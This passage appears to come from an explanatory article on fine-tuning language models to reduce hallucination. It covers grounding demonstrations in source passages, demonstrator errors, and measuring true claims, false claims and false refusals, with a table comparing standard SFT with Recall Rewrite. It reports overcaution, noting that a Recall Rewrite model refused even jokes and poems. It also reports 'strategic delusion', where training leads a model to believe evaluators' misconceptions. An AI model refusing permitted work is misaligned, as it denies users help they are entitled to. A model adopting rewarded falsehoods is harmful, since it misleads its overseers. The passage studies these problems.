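A developer can also keep the 85% figure in the answer and add a passage containing that figure to the prompt. The model then has grounds for the claim, and the demonstration teaches it to use a source. Ren and colleagues found that adding the necessary facts to prompts prevented some of the damage from unfamiliar answers.

This works only if the passage covers everything the answer needs, and training doesn't reveal when it fails to. To find a gap, the developer would have to check every claim in the answer against the prompt, which takes nearly as much work as checking what the model recalls.

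The method also doesn't show the model what to do when a user provides no passage. A search tool can supply one, but Evans and colleagues point out that this shifts much of the problem to finding reliable sources. If the model refuses whenever its sources don't closely match the question, it avoids errors but becomes less useful.

### When the model knows more than the demonstrator

As models store more facts, more of the mismatches between model and demonstrator will be the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator writes that people use only 10% of their brains, but the model has learned that this is false. A developer has reason to delete the claim, both because it is false and because the model does not recall it. Replacing the whole answer with a refusal would be wrong, however, because the model can give a correct answer. With a strong model, a developer should therefore check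 the facts in a demonstration before treating a failed recall test as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge.

Checking also becomes harder. Evans and colleagues compare people judging a much more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. People disagree about what is true even with ordinary questions. When an outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 TruthfulQA questions, 7% of the choices differed from the answer key, though some of these were probably the researcher's own mistakes.

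A developer who can't check the facts might instead check whether the model believes its answers. But if human evaluators share a misconception and reward answers that agree with it, training may lead the model to believe it too, a problem called strategic delusion. A test of honesty would not detect this change. Evans and colleagues suggest having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, so that supervision improves along with the models. However, helpers that share the same false beliefs will approve the same errors.

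### What to measure

A developer comparing training sets needs to measure at least the share of the model's claims that are true, the number of true claims, and the rate of false refusals. The share alone is misleading because a model can raise it by saying less, while the number of true claims alone rewards guessing.

Becker and colleagues' comparison of standard SFT with Recall Rewrite shows why the number of true claims matters. These are averages per answer, for prompts that both models answered:

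| Test | Standard SFT, true claims | Standard SFT, false claims | Recall Rewrite, true claims | Recall Rewrite, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | 17.1 | 4.5 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| Biographies | 14.7 | 15.6 | 10.3 | 8.0 |

In biographies, Recall Rewrite removed 7.6 false claims but lost 4.4 true ones. This is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good. On WildHalu, it removed 1.9 false claims but lost 3.3 true ones, so a false claim would have to do more than 1.7 times as much harm as a true claim does good. The method can therefore suit a medical assistant but be too cautious for one that recommends films.

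Counting true claims can favor vague answers, because vague statements are easy to get right. Becker and colleagues note that a fact-checker may accept the claim that a singer "has released several albums" even when the biography describes a person who doesn't exist. The developer should therefore read a sample of answers or give more weight to specific claims.

A developer can measure false refusals by collecting questions that the base model answers correctly and counting how many the fine-tuned model refuses. The test should include tasks that need no stored facts, since the Recall Rewrite model also refused to write jokes and poems. Common misconceptions need a separate test, because a fine-tuned model can answer every question the base model got right and still repeat all of the base model's false claims.
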